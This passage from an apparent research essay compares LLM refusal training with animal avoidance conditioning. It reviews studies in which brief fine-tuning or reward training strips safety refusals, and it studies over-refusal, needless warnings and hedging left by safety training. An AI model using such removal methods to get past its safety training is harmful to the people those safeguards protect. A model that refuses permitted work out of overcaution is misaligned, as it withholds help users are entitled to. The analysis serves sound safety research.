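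One reason may be that real answers can comply partially. Microsoft's judge graded answers on a scale, so training could favor a slightly more forthcoming answer before any answer fully complied. Suppose that a model gives a half-compliant answer one time in 32, and that once it usually does so, it complies fully one time in 32. Its initial chance of full compliance is then about 1 in 1,000. If each step earns half the reward and the steps happen one after the other, each takes about 76 units of time. The two steps take about 150 units in total, compared with 1,013 for a single step to full compliance. Animal trainers use a similar method when they reward successive approximations to a trick.

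The starting probability could matter just as much. A mild request might get a compliant answer one time in ten, and at that rate on-policy training takes only about four times as long as fine-tuning. GRPO also divides each score's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives rare exceptions more weight. If one answer in a group of eight complies, this makes the early stages about 2.6 times as fast, but it doesn't help when all eight refuse.

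The calculation also gives each request its own $\theta$, but in a real model all requests share the same weights. Training on a request that the model sometimes answers can therefore change its response to one that it almost never answers. This seems the most important correction, because it could explain both why refusals disappear quickly and why the change spreads to other requests.

Microsoft's result seriously weakens the third step of the avoidance analogy, the claim that a model which always refuses never learns that complying has become safe. The model may be able to learn this from milder requests, without complying with the most forbidden ones. But Microsoft rewarded compliance, which makes $d$ positive, so even this experiment did not test what happens when a penalty simply stops.

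### The case for refutation

Even so, the case against the analogy is strong. A handful of examples can remove most refusals from a model that developers trained with thousands or more, and the loss spreads across topics. Rewarding the model's own answers can also work, so nobody has to supply compliant ones. Refusal isn't known to return on its own, whereas people in Vervliet and Indekeu's experiments went back to avoiding a shock after response prevention. Some of the dogs kept jumping even when jumping brought the shock. Defenders of the analogy can object that the procedure in each removal experiment wasn't quite extinction, but the analogy predicts nothing if they object to every possible experiment.

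Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Ten training examples are not comparable with ten trials in a shuttle box, because each example gives the model a target for every token of a written answer and may be repeated several times during training, while a dog gets one outcome per trial. The dogs are also an extreme case. Rats in several experiments gave up avoidance more readily, so a response can be avoidance without being as persistent as the dogs' was.

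How easily a model loses its refusals also depends on the replies it learned them from. Huang and colleagues trained base models on four sets of safe replies, ranging from a fixed template to replies in many styles, and then fine-tuned them on either unsafe answers or ordinary instructions. Among equally safe models, those trained on more uniform replies lost their safety faster. This is close to the comparison missing from the work on varied refusal openings, and it suggests that refusals are easy to remove partly because the training data is repetitive. All the models learned by imitation, so the experiment can't show whether penalties would have made a difference.

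The hardest objection to answer is that compliance spreads across topics. An animal's extinction learning is tied to the place and time in which it happened, but a model that learns to comply in one area often becomes more compliant everywhere. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) found that training a model to answer harmless requests that it was inclined to refuse also made it comply with harmful ones. The paper explains that the model learns to suppress refusal in general, including for requests outside the training data. This would leave the old tendency in place, as extinction seems to do. But the learning would still be much less specific than extinction in animals, and the analogy gives no reason to expect that.

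The findings are therefore strong evidence against the idea that refusal resists all attempts to remove it, but much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that refusal would persist after the penalty that produced it is gone. The narrower claim may well be true of models, though perhaps only for the uninteresting reason that training changes nothing when all responses earn the same reward.

### Does refusal ever return unaided?

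A stored model's weights don't change, so its refusals can't return just because time passes. The absence of spontaneous recovery is therefore not evidence about what the model has learned. A fairer test would be to train the model on unrelated material for a while, or change the setting in which it receives a request, and see whether its refusals return.

Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, looked directly for spontaneous recovery in small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. These had one or two layers and learned associations between items within a single input, without any change to their weights. Some of the networks update their associations by a rule that also appears in a standard theory of animal conditioning:

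$$\Delta V = \alpha(\lambda - V)$$

Here $V$ is the strength of an association, $\lambda$ is the actual outcome, and $\alpha$ is the speed of learning. When the outcome stops, $\lambda$ is zero and $V$ shrinks towards zero. The rule includes no second memory that could later fade and let the original association return.

In trained one-layer networks that used this rule, presenting the signal without its outcome removed 96% of the learned response. Qiao then tested 60 trained networks for recovery in 20 settings, and the largest average rise in any setting was 0.29% of the original response. An earlier version of the test showed an apparent recovery of about 8%, which disappeared when Qiao compared the extinguished signal with one the network had never seen and kept the tests within the range of positions used in training. Anyone who looks for returning refusals will need similar controls.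 The result has little bearing on refusal, which models learn through changes to their weights. Standard attention in language models also doesn't exactly match any of the conditioning rules Qiao studied.

*Reawakening knowledge* (2024) reports something closer to unaided return. When large language models train repeatedly on the same documents in a fixed order, they forget each document while training on the others but begin to recover it before they see it again. Smaller networks don't do this. The recovery is evidence that models can retain much of what they seem to have forgotten. But it depends on the regular order, and the experiments concern documents rather than refusals.

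Testing models in a changed setting has produced more relevant evidence. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 256 extra examples of refusal and another on 10,000, then weakened refusal in both with the same harmless fine-tuning. When the researchers started the answers with a refusal-like opening, the rate of harmful answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the first copy and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the second. Base models also respond to such openings, so the effect in a single model is ambiguous. The difference between the two copies is more informative because it suggests that additional refusal training left something for the opening to bring out. However, the researchers had to start the refusals themselves, and the difference isn't a clean measure of what was hidden because the second copy had also lost less of its refusal during the fine-tuning.

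None of these studies shows a model resuming refusals without a prompt or retraining, but none included the most obvious test, which is to remove refusal, train the model on unrelated text and see whether refusal rises more than in a base model trained on the same text. The lack of evidence for unaided return therefore reflects a lack of testing and possibly also a difference from animals.

### Compliance as the suppressed behavior

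Conditioning research suggests another interpretation of easy removal. Punishment often suppresses a response without erasing it, so if training penalizes compliance, we should expect compliance to come back readily when circumstances change. On this reading, a small fine-tuning run mainly restores an older tendency to answer rather than overcoming a well-learned avoidance response. The GPT-2 toxicity experiment fits this reading well, as does the fact that safety-trained models often continue a harmful answer that someone else has started.

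This reading supports the finding that punished behavior can survive in animals, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding that their learned avoidance persists. Both findings apply to the same training, because the model avoids the penalty for complying by refusing. Someone could therefore explain any result by calling refusals suppressed compliance if they are easy to remove and persistent avoidance if they are not. The suppression reading is useful only if a test could show it to be wrong.

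A model that was trained longer on a behavior before it was suppressed should relearn it faster than a model trained for less time, even when the two currently behave alike. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained models towards a behavior for different lengths of time, trained them away from it until they scored about the same as at the start, and then repeated the original training. Models with more initial training relearned the behavior faster.

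This result could easily have gone the other way, so it is good evidence that reversed training leaves a residue. It also supplies some of the baseline missing from the studies in which one or ten examples restored refusal. But the effect appeared for safe replies, misaligned replies, and both positive and negative film reviews, and all three training stages used imitation, with no penalties. The residue therefore seems to be a general effect of training a model one way and then the opposite way, and the hidden behavior can as easily be refusal as compliance.

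A sharper test would check whether penalties in particular suppress compliance. Researchers could train two copies of a model until they refuse equally often, one by penalizing its own compliant answers and the other by having it imitate refusals, and then reward compliance in both. If penalties mostly suppress compliance while imitation builds a new habit, compliance should return faster in the penalized copy. If it returned at the same speed or more slowly, that would count against the suppression reading's claim about penalties. The avoidance analogy predicts a slower return in the penalized copy, and the simple calculation predicts no difference.

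### A matched experiment

To test the analogy itself, researchers would have to withdraw the penalty and continue training the model on its own answers. They could teach a model to avoid an innocuous subject, such as gardening, and study how that avoidance fades, so the test wouldn't require a model that helps with anything dangerous.

The researchers would start with several copies of one base model and train them to the same refusal rate, some by penalizing answers and others by having them imitate refusals. Each copy should still answer perhaps one gardening question in ten, because if it answered only one in a million, almost nothing would change under any theory. They would then stop penalizing answers and keep training on the same questions. One comparison group would get the same amount of training with the penalty still in place, and another would train only on unrelated questions.

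We would learn little from scoring answers and refusals exactly alike, because the expected push is then zero for any behavior. Scoring should slightly favor answering, just as the dog saves some effort by staying put. With $d = 0.05$ and a 1 in 10 starting chance of answering, reaching even odds would take about 266 units of time by the simple calculation. Standard GRPO would be unsuitable, because dividing by the standard deviation can turn a slight advantage into a large one. A longer delay in the penalized copies than in the imitating ones would be the first good evidence that refusal persists as avoidance does. Researchers could add a version of response prevention by supplying the first words of an answer on some trials, scoring the results neutrally and then checking whether refusals return when the model generates its own opening.

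Throughout, researchers would need to measure refusals, false claims of incapacity, needless warnings and hedging separately, since removing open refusals can leave other cautious behavior in place. A model that stopped refusing but still added warnings about garden tools would have changed less than its refusal rate suggested. Ball and Gunaydin make a similar point about animals, whose persistent avoidance can come from remaining fear or from habit. Measuring only avoidance can't distinguish the two. Researchers should also probe whether the model still separates gardening questions from others.

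*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this experiment. It compares fine-tuning on supplied solutions with on-policy training on mathematics or programming that rewarded correct answers but not safety. On 1,418 unsafe requests, fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 25 percentage points, while on-policy training lowered it by 3. The researchers conclude that on-policy training with checkable rewards maintains safety.

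However, the average fell only because of two models built on a mathematical base model that had given harmful answers about 60% of the time. In the three models that started from a chat version, the rate of harmful answers rose slightly, by 0.6, 2.3 and 4.0 percentage points. The largest rise, from 9.8% to 13.8%, was in a model with 32 billion parameters. It is too big to be chance variation between requests, but it comes from a single training run. The rate rose by 15 and 34 points in two models fine-tuned from the same starting point, so on-policy training still did far less damage.

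Their theory helps explain why. The training includes a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. If $g(r)$ is the chance that a kind of answer $r$ is correct, the best policy reweights the starting probabilities like this:

$$p_{\text{new}}(r) \propto p_{\text{start}}(r)\, e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

When all answers to a request have the same $g$, the factor cancels and the best policy is the starting model. Refusals persist for the same reason that nothing changes when $d = 0$, and there is also a pull back towards the original behavior.

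But the training never included the unsafe requests, so it wasn't extinction. It was like taking a dog out of the shuttle box, teaching it something else and putting it back. The researchers also didn't set out to compare refusals learned through penalties with refusals learned in other ways. They measured harmful answers but not over-refusal, warnings or hedging.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) made a related comparison between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on another model's answers, and its measures of forgetting included two safety test sets. It also tested fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, which helps separate the effect of who wrote an answer from the effect of the reward. Here too, the model was trained on new tasks instead of continuing the old ones without a penalty.

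*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) has a better starting point, because its models first received safety training through reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained the models further, in one condition using reinforcement learning on general preferences, and measured their refusals of harmful requests. That condition was meant to probe the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, so the new reward may have actively favored compliance. The design would be much closer to extinction if refusing and complying received nearly equal scores on the original requests.

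Researchers who want to study overcaution left by penalties may already have a suitable model. When Chen and colleagues used ordinary GRPO to make four reasoning models safer, over-refusal stayed at 6.4% or below in three of them but rose from 0.4% to 25.6% in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. That model refuses enough harmless requests for researchers to measure a decline, and answers enough of them for on-policy training to reinforce those answers.
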